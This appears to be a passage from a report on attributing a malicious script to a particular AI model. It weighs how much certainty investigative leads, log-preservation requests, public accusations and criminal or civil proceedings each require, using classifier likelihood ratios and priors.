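A classifier's label is enough when investigators only need a lead. A wrong label wastes some hours of work, and they may discover the mistake when they examine the next piece of evidence. They should record the likelihood ratio and the versions it is based on so that a colleague can update the result.

Asking a company to preserve its logs requires even less certainty about the model. If a letter takes two hours to write and losing the right log would add 200 hours of other work, it is worth writing to any company whose model has more than a 1% chance of being the one used. All four named candidates are above that threshold, including Gemini, which is at just under 2% after accounting for the script and the file. For Qwen, the letter should go to whichever service hosted the model. In the United States, government agencies can require communications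 and remote-computing providers to keep existing records for 90 days, and can extend this by another 90. The freight company can only ask, so it may need the police to act quickly.

A public accusation needs much stronger evidence. Even if the 67% for DeepSeek were well calibrated, the investigators would be wrong one time in three, and a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the original claim. Unit 42 named DeepSeek because it had the session logs. Without such records, the freight company could say that an AI model probably wrote the script, but not name the model. If it names one, it should state which artifact it attributes to that model and say that the model's developer is not necessarily responsible for the attack.

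A court usually wants to know who is responsible, and identifying the model is only one step in showing that. If investigators are 90% sure of the model, 90% sure that they have found the right account given the model, and 90% sure that the suspect controlled the account, they are only 73% sure of all three. That falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, the usual criminal standard in English-speaking countries.

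Civil courts there generally ask only whether a claim is more likely than not. Whether OpenAI's probability meets that standard depends on the prior. It is 61% under one prior and 39% under another, and the script contains no evidence of which prior is right. An expert witness could more safely testify that the label is about five times as likely for an OpenAI script as for a Qwen script, and explain how researchers measured this. Teuwen points out that forensic experts may have trouble interpreting a neural network's output when a prosecution needs convincing evidence.

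Records can make most of this argument unnecessary. If police seized a suspect's computer and found a prompt log like those Biasini describes, containing the freight company's script word for word, and the provider's record matched the log, the court would not need an opinion about style.
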